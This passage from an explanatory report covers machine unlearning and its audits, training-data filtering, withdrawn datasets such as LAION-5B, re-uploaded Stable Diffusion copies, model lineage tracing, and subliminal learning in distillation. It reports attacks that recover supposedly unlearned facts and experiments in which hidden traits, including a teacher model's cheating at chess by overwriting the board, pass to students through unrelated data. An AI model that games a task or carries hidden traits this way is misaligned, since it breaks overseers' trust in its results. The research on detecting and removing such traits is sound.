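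On Gemma, forget quality was even more misleading. NPO and SimNPO both scored 0.73, but NPO left 0.23 bits and SimNPO left 0.13. RMU scored only 0.56 but left the least, 0.07 bits.

The numbers are rough estimates. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to what the original model's hidden states reveal, so the total should not depend on the unlearning method. For Llama, however, the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. If both methods started from the same model, part of that difference must come from errors in the estimates. Goel and colleagues say their technique gives a lower bound on residual knowledge, so here too a low figure cannot confirm that nothing remains.

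RMU did best in the audit for all three models, but Deeb and Roger, and later Xiao and colleagues, recovered most of the facts it had supposedly removed. The experiments used different facts, so they don't directly contradict each other. And the audit tests whether a text was in the forget set, as membership inference does, not whether the model can still produce the facts in it. Even so, a developer could not rely on RMU's low residual score as proof that the facts were gone.

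The audit seems to measure something useful. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to two attacks that reverse unlearning, and the audit's results correlated with this vulnerability more strongly than those of a leading membership inference test. Goel and colleagues also use the probes to check individual questions. For a question about one invented author, the probe's confidence that it belonged to the forget set fell from 0.95 on the original model to 0.17 on the unlearned one. For a question about another, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.85, which suggests the unlearning had failed. The researchers propose that the model decline to answer questions like the second one.

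Both the audit and this filter need the original model's hidden states, so a developer would have to keep a copy of the model it was asked to change. An outside auditor would need access to the internal calculations of both the original and the changed model.

### Leaving the text out before training

A model retains nothing from a text it never trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered the training data to remove documents about biology that someone could misuse, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on unfiltered data.

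The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document with two or more. In the other version, a small language model checked such documents from the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

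Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard set of questions about this material, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options together. In that second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

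The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Models protected by methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the leading methods applied after training.

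One would expect this if the knowledge is really missing, because retraining then has to teach the facts from the beginning rather than just uncover them. Anyone retraining a filtered model therefore needs suitable text, and the dataset used here, together with its test questions, cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They also did not compare filtering with the methods of Xiao and colleagues, which appeared later.

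The protection from filtering fails when a user supplies the information. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a scientific paper's summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states for text on the chosen subject, could prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. An arrest reported in one local newspaper is knowledge of the first kind. But the developer would have to know about the woman's request and add her name to the filter before training began. If she asked later, the developer would have to retrain the whole model to filter out the report. A filter based on a list of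 terms could also miss a report that misspelled her name.

### Working out or looking up a removed fact

A model can sometimes state a removed fact without having kept it. Suppose a developer removes every sentence that gives the WHO's founding year from the training data but leaves an article about its 75th anniversary in 2023. The model can still subtract 75 from 2023 to get 1948.

As with the second newspaper's story, this is a failure only if the developer promised that the model would no longer know the fact. To keep that promise, the developer would also have to remove the anniversary and every other clue, even though each is true and may be useful. A more capable model can presumably infer more from the same clues, so a removal that worked for one model might fail for its successor.

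Inference can also make a test of unlearning hard to interpret, because a model that answers correctly after retraining might have used a clue rather than hidden memory. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by applying their definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. For example, general knowledge rules out the WHO being a million years old, but does not settle whether it began in 1948 or 1949. They point out that their test cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because such a skill does not divide into unrelated parts. To test facts that can be inferred from clues, a researcher would need to compare the model with a second one that had seen the clues but never the fact. If both did equally well, there would be no sign of hidden memory.

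A model with a search tool doesn't need clues, because it can look up what it was made to forget. O'Brien and colleagues note that when dangerous information is easy to find online, the model adds little, since a person could run the same search. This is less reassuring for the woman, because a landlord might never think to look for an old arrest, but an AI assistant asked to check an applicant could find the newspaper's page and summarize it.

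Keeping knowledge out of the weights can also be useful when the developer controls access to that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could put sensitive material in a separate database and let its model use the database only for trusted users. This would work much like sealing a criminal record, but it would not help with a report that a newspaper still publishes. In that case, the developer could only block the answer or leave it to the newspaper to take the page down.

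## Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

A developer can filter material out before training only if it knows the material is there, and many developers train on datasets that someone else assembled. The publisher of a dataset can withdraw it, but by then other people have usually downloaded it and built new datasets from it. Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two collections of images of people, after their creators withdrew them in 2019. The publisher of LAION-5B, a list of links to images, withdrew it in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024, but people still had copies of the old one.

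### MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for face recognition research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts its size at about 10 million images of about 100,000 people. The people were supposed to be celebrities, but many were fairly ordinary people with some presence online, and nobody had asked for their consent. BusinessDay lists IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba and Nvidia among the companies that used it.

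DukeMTMC came from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) explains that the cameras filmed people in 2014 without their consent. Researchers used the footage to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next.

Both datasets went offline in 2019, around the time independent researchers and the Financial Times published critical reports about them. Microsoft told the newspaper it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized in Duke's student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. The dataset's website simply stopped working, so someone looking for the data there would not have seen the apology.

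In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced the later use of each dataset. They searched papers that cited it for the names of other datasets and models made from it. They then collected the roughly 1,400 papers per dataset that cited the original or its best-known derivatives, and Peng read a 20% sample to see which data each paper had used.

The sample contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers published in 2020. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. Some of these projects had probably started before the withdrawals, since a paper can take many months to appear. But the count missed papers that used derivatives the researchers didn't know about, and it covered only published research.

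Very few of these papers used the original files. For DukeMTMC, 72 of the 73 uses were of derived datasets, mostly DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images cropped from the footage. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses were of the original, 17 were of derived datasets and 26 were of models already trained on it. Deleting every copy of the two originals, but nothing made from them, would have prevented at most 12 of the 127 uses.

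### Missing notices and lost licences

Neither withdrawal included a request to stop using the data. After DukeMTMC disappeared, a student asked on Reddit for a copy to use in a thesis, explaining that all the papers on the problem seemed to use it. Two other people mentioned the privacy investigations but still asked where to find the data.

The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, were much clearer, asking people to stop using it and delete any downloaded copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows that Papers with Code, a website that catalogued datasets, put a warning on its page for Tiny Images. A warning seems better than silence, but Peng and colleagues did not measure whether this one reduced use.

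The official copies of the licences disappeared with the websites. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M had allowed only non-commercial research and had prohibited anyone from distributing the dataset or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues could find this licence only in a web archive. They found 21 code repositories that had offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Three kept the non-commercial restriction, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. DukeMTMC's licence let people share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, so the makers of DukeMTMC-ReID did not need permission.

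Researchers often could not tell which data a paper had used. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier like those journals give articles. Seven papers mentioned a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M, of which there were several, without specifying which one. A conference trying to reject papers that used withdrawn data would have had trouble recognizing them.

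### Later use

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, and compared this with the earlier count of 21. The difference is poor evidence of a decline, because the later search used the dataset's name, while Peng and colleagues had searched for the names of models trained on it.

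MS-Celeb-1M was still in use in 2026. *FunFace* (2026), which proposes a new face recognition method, reports results on data derived from it. The paper notes the withdrawal and does not redistribute the data, but uses it for a fair comparison with earlier work. A face recognition score depends on the training data as well as the method, so a researcher who changes both cannot tell which one improved the result. A withdrawn dataset therefore remains useful as long as researchers are trying to improve on results that depend on it.

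In October, *How Private is Private?* (2026) also used a cleaned version called MS1MV2. It acknowledges the criticism of how Microsoft collected the original images, and describes the licence as permitting research use and "derivative processing". Microsoft's licence let researchers modify the data, but according to Peng and colleagues it did not let them share the result, so MS1MV2 probably should never have been available to download.

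### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit research organization, built LAION-5B from pages on the public web. The dataset has more than 5.8 billion entries, each with a link to an image and some accompanying text. It doesn't contain the images themselves, so developers have to download them from the websites that host them. Parts of the dataset were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

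In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* counts 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations had confirmed 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers examined about 32 million entries and thought the confirmed number was probably "a significant undercount".

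LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset on December 19, at first "temporarily", and acknowledged that European data protection law required it to delete this material immediately. LAION also urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links. Eight months later, LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

### Removing images without looking at them

LAION could not open the links to check the suspected images, because the images might have been illegal. It compared hashes of the image files instead, much as California's data brokers compare hashed phone numbers.

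LAION already had a hash for each image in the dataset. It had calculated them in early 2023, after researchers showed that someone could slip false data into a model's training by replacing the image behind a link. Child protection organizations keep hashes of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave LAION about 16 million of these hashes, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION's software deleted every entry whose hash appeared on these lists, so nobody at LAION had to see an image or visit a link.

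The Canadian hashes matched 1,129 entries, the British ones 18, and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because some entries were on more than one list. LAION estimates that more than half of the removed links no longer worked.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images, which seems to contradict Thiel's "undercount". The true number could be higher, by an unknown amount. LAION's figure covers only images known to its partners by July 2024, and matching cannot find an abuse image that nobody has reported. LAION's exact hashes also miss images that have been resized or slightly edited. Thiel had also used PhotoDNA, which gives similar codes to images that look alike, and software that estimates what an image shows.

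LAION partly made up for this by removing far more than the matches. It discarded about 65 million entries that an automatic classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version of the release leaves out about 176 million entries, including most pornography. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the images might reveal private information about children.

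People who still have the old list can compare it with the new one and delete every entry that appears only in the old list. This works much like Pennsylvania's list of expunged cases, except that a list of just the 2,236 links would have told readers where to find abuse images. LAION's extra removals make those links harder to pick out by mixing them with tens of millions of others.

### Old downloads and trained models

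The cleaned list protects people who download it and use it to collect images, but it does nothing about an old list on someone else's computer unless that person chooses to compare the two. The Stanford Internet Observatory had already warned in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that it is hard to stop the distribution of an open dataset when no central authority hosts the data.

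Suppose the newspaper in the invented shoplifting case printed a photograph of the woman, and LAION-5B linked to it. In 2022 a developer downloads the photograph and trains an image generator on it. If LAION later deletes the link, a new developer won't find the photograph through the list. But the first developer still has the file and a model trained on it. The newspaper may also still have the photograph online, and taking it down there wouldn't delete the first developer's copy.

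Thiel's report treats these as separate problems and makes different recommendations for people who keep copies of the dataset and people who alter or host models trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements. Those improvements were to the list, and people can copy and modify a trained model as easily as a dataset.

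### Why a court has more power over its buyers

A court that sells records in bulk has signed a contract with each buyer, but a dataset's publisher may not know who has downloaded it. People could get DukeMTMC, for example, without giving its creators any information, according to *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan.

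| | Pennsylvania's courts | DukeMTMC's creators | LAION since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know who has copies? | They know the direct buyers | No | LAION collects details from people who request the cleaned list, but did not track the old one |
| Can they send deletions? | They send each buyer a list | They had no list of recipients | Anyone with the old list can compare it with the new one |
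| Can they withdraw access? | They can stop future deliveries | They closed their own website, but not other people's | LAION can refuse new requests |

A dataset's publisher would not have the same power even with a complete list of recipients, because it usually has no continuing deliveries to cut off. MS-Celeb-1M was finished in 2016, so anyone who already had a copy lost nothing when Microsoft closed the website. A publisher could threaten to withhold later versions, but this would matter only to people who wanted them.

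LAION now releases its data through Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. Users must state their affiliation and accept that the data may contain disturbing content. This gated access lets LAION contact them if it finds another problem. However, the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence generally lets people pass copies on, so LAION's record of who has it will probably be incomplete.

LAION argues that openness also makes datasets safer, because anyone can inspect them. Thiel could find the abuse images because the list was public, while many companies do not disclose what they train on. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which audited an earlier LAION dataset, warns that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, since it does little about the underlying problems. Closing a dataset also makes it harder for outsiders to study models already trained on it. A publisher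 could keep a copy for approved researchers, just as a court can seal a file without destroying it, but someone would have to decide whom to approve. For abuse images, even a restricted archive would usually be illegal.

### Hosts, conferences and journals

Dataset hosts have no common procedure for withdrawals. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* found that creators often remove a dataset without giving a reason or telling people not to use it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that the developer of a test dataset publish a report on its flaws and notify users. If the developer has abandoned the dataset, a government agency or industry group could add it to a public list. The proposal also allows for a corrected version when only part of the data is faulty, which is roughly what LAION released.

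A host usually acts after someone complains. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected were abusive or harmful images of minors. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered the dataset since 2019. After the centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available there. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that, of 50 academic projects it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset's images and 29 had used a classifier trained on them. A removal notice does not affect the classifier.

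Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a dataset, relies on uploaders to describe where their data came from. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Australian researchers Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett found 124 published papers based on two medical datasets with no credible origin. Kaggle said the datasets did not violate its terms and left them online. By then, the journal *Scientific Reports* had retracted three of the papers because their authors could not show where the data came from.

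Journals and conferences have power over academic researchers that dataset publishers lack, because researchers need to publish. In *About Datasets*, Kellenberger tells conference authors that papers generally should not use withdrawn datasets such as DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M. Authors may still use one if they explain why they need it, for example because no other fair comparison is possible. *FunFace* gives that reason, so the exception may cover much of the remaining academic use.

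In 2021, two years after MS-Celeb-1M went offline, the leading computer vision conference CVPR added advice on withdrawn datasets to its *Reviewer Guidelines*. For its 2026 meeting, CVPR encouraged but did not require authors to check how an existing dataset was collected and whether people had consented. A company that never publishes its research can ignore these guidelines.

Some researchers have dealt with withdrawals voluntarily. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark assembled from three decades of older datasets, leaves out every withdrawn dataset its creators knew of and promises to remove any withdrawn later. They can keep that promise only if they learn of each withdrawal.

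Notices often fail to reach copies even when the original source displays them clearly. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a large collection of research papers used to train language models. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. OpenAlex, a public index of research, correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in another sample. The makers of a training dataset could check such an index before each release, just as a screening company can check the court's records before it sells a report.

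## Removal after a model has been copied, fine-tuned or distilled

In August 2024, Runway took down the main download page of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on pictures from LAION-5B. Copies that other people uploaded were soon among the most popular models on the same website. People also build new models from old ones, and whether a new model keeps the removed information depends on how they build it.

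### What people make from a model and its data

Suppose a developer trains a language model on the newspaper report of the woman's arrest, releases the model, and later deletes the report and makes the model unlearn it. By then there may be many derived artifacts (things made from the removed data or from a model trained on it).

Many of these contain the model's own weights. The developer has checkpoints from training and backups of its servers. Other people may have quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so the model runs on a smaller computer. They may have fine-tuned the model on new data, or merged it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. Some will have made adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work only with the original model.

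In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the original model, the teacher. The student never receives the teacher's weights. Developers also use models to generate synthetic data, which is text or images for training other models.

Software also makes embeddings, search indexes and caches directly from the data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a document so that a program can find similar ones. A search index records which documents contain which words, and a cache stores pages or answers that a program is likely to need again.

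The developer's deletion does not reach any of these by itself, except where an index or cache updates automatically.

| Derived artifact | What can remain | What removal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and backups | The old weights | The developer deletes them, or repeats the unlearning after restoring one |
| Quantized copies | The old weights, rounded | Each holder compresses the corrected model instead |
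| Fine-tuned models | Most of what the old weights stored | Each holder fine-tunes the corrected model instead |
| Adapters | The old model they run on, and anything their own training added | Each user switches to the corrected model and checks the adapter |
| Merged models | A share of the old weights | Somebody repeats the merge with corrected models |
| Distilled students | Whatever the student learned from the teacher's outputs | The student's developer retrains it or unlearns the report |
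| Synthetic data | Text about the arrest, and possibly hidden traces of the teacher | Each holder deletes it or generates it again |
| Embeddings and search indexes | An entry for the report | The operator deletes the entry or rebuilds the index |
| Caches | A copy of the report or of an answer about it | The operator clears the cache, or the copy expires |

The items in the last two rows are more like court records than model weights, because each entry belongs to a particular document and the operator can usually look up the entry.

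Even repeating a merge may not be enough. An equal merge of models $A$ and $B$ has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_B$$

If unlearning changes $A$'s weights by $\delta$, a new equal-weight average of $A$ and $B$ changes by only $\delta/2$, which may be too little to suppress knowledge of the arrest. Model $B$ may also have been trained on the report.

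### Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by people who work on AI safety, reports that users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in a month, more than any other image generator there. The writers had asked Hugging Face why it hosted a model trained on data that included abuse images. They then found that the model was gone, but Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model.

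According to ABC News, Runway removed the model on Thursday, August 29. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. It did not mention the training data in that explanation, so it is unclear whether the abuse images influenced the decision.

A community group had a copy on Hugging Face by September 7, nine days after the removal. Hugging Face has listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy, though the period they cover is unclear.

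*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) ranks the models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" had another 1.1%. Judging by their names and dates, both are re-uploads of the 2022 Stable Diffusion model. Together they had 3.5% of downloads, more than the top entry, the language model DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%.

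Someone who finds a copy may not learn why the model is controversial. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the description attached to one mirror, calls the original "deprecated" and says the mirror has no link to Runway. It warns that LAION-5B contains adult material but does not mention the abuse images. The card also says that version 1.5 was trained from the weights of version 1.2, and that a later model for filling in missing parts of pictures was trained from version 1.5.

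In the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 asked for access to the model's missing page in order to train a customized version. Another user explained that the page no longer existed and recommended a mirror with "the same content". *frameyard-sd15-base*, also on Hugging Face, offers a file "copied unchanged" from the mirror, so that file would stay online if the mirror were taken down.

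Civitai, another site for sharing models, still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it when IEEE Spectrum's article appeared. Its spokesperson said the company did not know what data version 1.5 had trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

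A host that wanted to remove every exact copy of version 1.5 could compare file hashes, as LAION did with images. But quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes the file and therefore its hash, so the host would need another way to recognize the derived models.

### Tracing a model's descendants

Pennsylvania's courts know who bought their data, but a developer that publishes a model's weights usually has to rely on other people's descriptions of the models they derive from it.

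*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such descriptions to map family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those 18. If IBM had relied on each developer to pass a deletion on to the next, the developers of those two models could have stopped it from reaching the other 128.

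Information also gets lost from one generation to the next. On average, a derived model's description is about half as long as its parent's. Laufer and colleagues also found that about 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, yet many derived models carry standard licences without this condition. A clause requiring people to apply deletions could disappear in the same way.

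Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face list a parent model. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting relationships between models, puts the number of models there at 2.9 million in July and says that records of which model was fine-tuned from which are "almost entirely on the honor system".

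Researchers can infer some unrecorded relationships between models from their weights. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) calculates a distance between two models that ignores differences that don't affect their outputs, such as the order of their internal units. The distance is 0 for identical models and close to 1.57 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| A model before and after 100 steps of fine-tuning | 0.018 |
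| A model and its copy with 8 bits per weight | 0.020 |
| An equal merge and either of its parents | 0.14–0.15 |
| A model and its copy with 4 bits per weight | 0.26 |
| Two models trained separately on nearly the same text | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 1.565 |

The method easily identifies the compressed, fine-tuned and merged models. But it misses the relationship in the last row, where the smaller Llama began as a cut-down version of the larger one and then went through a long distillation. The two models trained on nearly the same text also look unrelated, so the distance can't be used to tell whether a model was trained on a withdrawn dataset.

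Comparing 1,000 models with eight billion weights each costs about $30, not counting the time to download them. A host could afford to search for descendants of a withdrawn model, but it would have to be careful about false matches. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a tool for detecting related models can make. On one benchmark, Ritch's method found 96.7% of related pairs with a false-match rate of 1%. At that rate, comparing one withdrawn model with three million unrelated ones would produce 30,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the benchmark contains only 90 unrelated pairs, too few to measure much lower rates.

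### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A distilled student can inherit something from its teacher even when nobody can see it in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeat the experiment with these steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
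2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning.

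More complicated traits can pass to a student too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes training a teacher to count letters and having it answer unrelated questions. The researchers removed anything about counting letters or spelling and trained a student on the rest. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, they made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

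These students started from the same base model as their teachers. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has different weights. A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show why the starting point matters. Both weights start at 1. The model answers a question about numbers with $a + b$, and its tendency to mention the woman's arrest is $b$. Training the teacher on the arrest raises $b$ to 2, so its answer about numbers changes from 2 to 3.

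A student starts with the original weights, $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and answers the question about numbers with $a + b$. Training it to answer 3 raises both weights to 1.5, because both affect the answer in the same way. Since $b$ is also the student's tendency to mention the arrest, that tendency rises from 1 to 1.5, although the arrest was not in its training data. Another model might answer the question about numbers with $a + c$, where $c$ is a separate weight. Training that model to answer 3 would leave $b$ unchanged.

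Cloud and colleagues' theory makes the same point about larger models. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $d$. Its outputs then change by about $Jd$, where $J$ lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its weights change by $s = \eta J^{\top}Jd$. Multiplying the two changes gives

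$$s \cdot d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs at all, whatever their subject.

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference even if the two don't share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted how often a student's preference for that animal was stronger than that of every comparison student, whose teachers had no such preference. These are the results for Pythia, a family of small language models.

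| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal, and the typical value is the median. Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, but the largest increase in the last row was 61.1 points. In OLMo, a second model family, sharing the starting weights increased transfer no more than sharing the training data did.

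Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small adapter, while Tang, Anand and Paulo still observed it.

### Filtering synthetic data

The developer might use the old model to write training texts for a new one. A filter can remove every text that names the woman, but the experiments show that the remaining texts could still carry other information from the old model. None of the experiments tested whether a single fact about a private person transfers this way, and one arrest may affect the texts too little for the new model to learn it. A skill or habit that the developer is trying to remove seems more likely to transfer.

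Altering the data does not reliably remove the hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it. But when Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

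How much a student model learns also depends on the form of its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word learned part of the task, while one trained only on the words the teacher chose learned just the format of the answers. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities may therefore pass on more of what the teacher learned than someone who only collects its text.

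It is safer to generate the data with a model that never learned the removed material. Developers would have to record which model produced each synthetic dataset, because a text filter cannot recover that information later.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation can also fail to pass on information from the original model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues, including Cloud, trained two language models with 100 million weights each, one on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They aimed to make the bilingual model forget Korean.

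The researchers first trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two made almost identical predictions in both languages. This would be nearly perfect unlearning by the usual behavioural tests. But when they then trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights had kept something that its outputs no longer showed.

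Lee and colleagues then trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same English-only teacher. This student learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. Both students had copied the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed came from their starting weights.

A developer usually has no such English-only model to imitate, so the researchers also tested a practical version. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a fresh student model to imitate it. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In a similar experiment, they removed multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. Distillation helped less there when the unlearning had already damaged addition and subtraction.

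Training a fresh student takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the researchers damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the student starts with 40% of each old weight plus some noise. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removed skill harder to relearn but requires more training. At the method's strongest setting, the student was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80% as much computation.

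It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, an advantage over filtering, which requires the developer to find every text about the subject. But distillation still used the unlabelled training data, including the Korean text, so a developer that had already deleted its data could not follow the same procedure exactly.

The results were weaker on Gemma 2, an existing model with about two billion weights. The method made knowledge about biology and computer security harder to relearn, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect the results were weaker because they did too little distillation, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training data.

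### Why some copies keep the information

Quantized and fine-tuned copies start with the teacher's weights, so they also inherit any knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. A student trained from random initialization learns only from those outputs, so if unlearning has removed Korean from them, the student has no examples from which to learn it. Without unlearning, distillation would teach the student Korean, just as a teacher whose outputs still name the woman can pass on the story of her arrest.

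A student with the same base as its teacher falls between a direct copy and a student trained from fresh weights. It does not receive the teacher's later changes directly, but its weights respond to the teacher's outputs in much the same way as the teacher's would, so faint differences in those outputs can recreate part of the change. A fresh student lacks this initial match, but the small, measurable transfer between Pythia models with different starting points suggests that fresh weights reduce the risk without eliminating it.

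Relearning speed also tests for skills more than for individual facts. A model needs many examples to learn Korean, so a student model that retains only a faint trace of it still has nearly all of it to learn. The fact that a named person was arrested contains far less information, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether distillation removes facts that small.

### Models on one company's servers and models anyone can download

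A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. It also controls every copy of the old weights, including backups, unless someone has stolen or leaked them. But other companies may have used the model's answers to distill it, and outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what it replaced.

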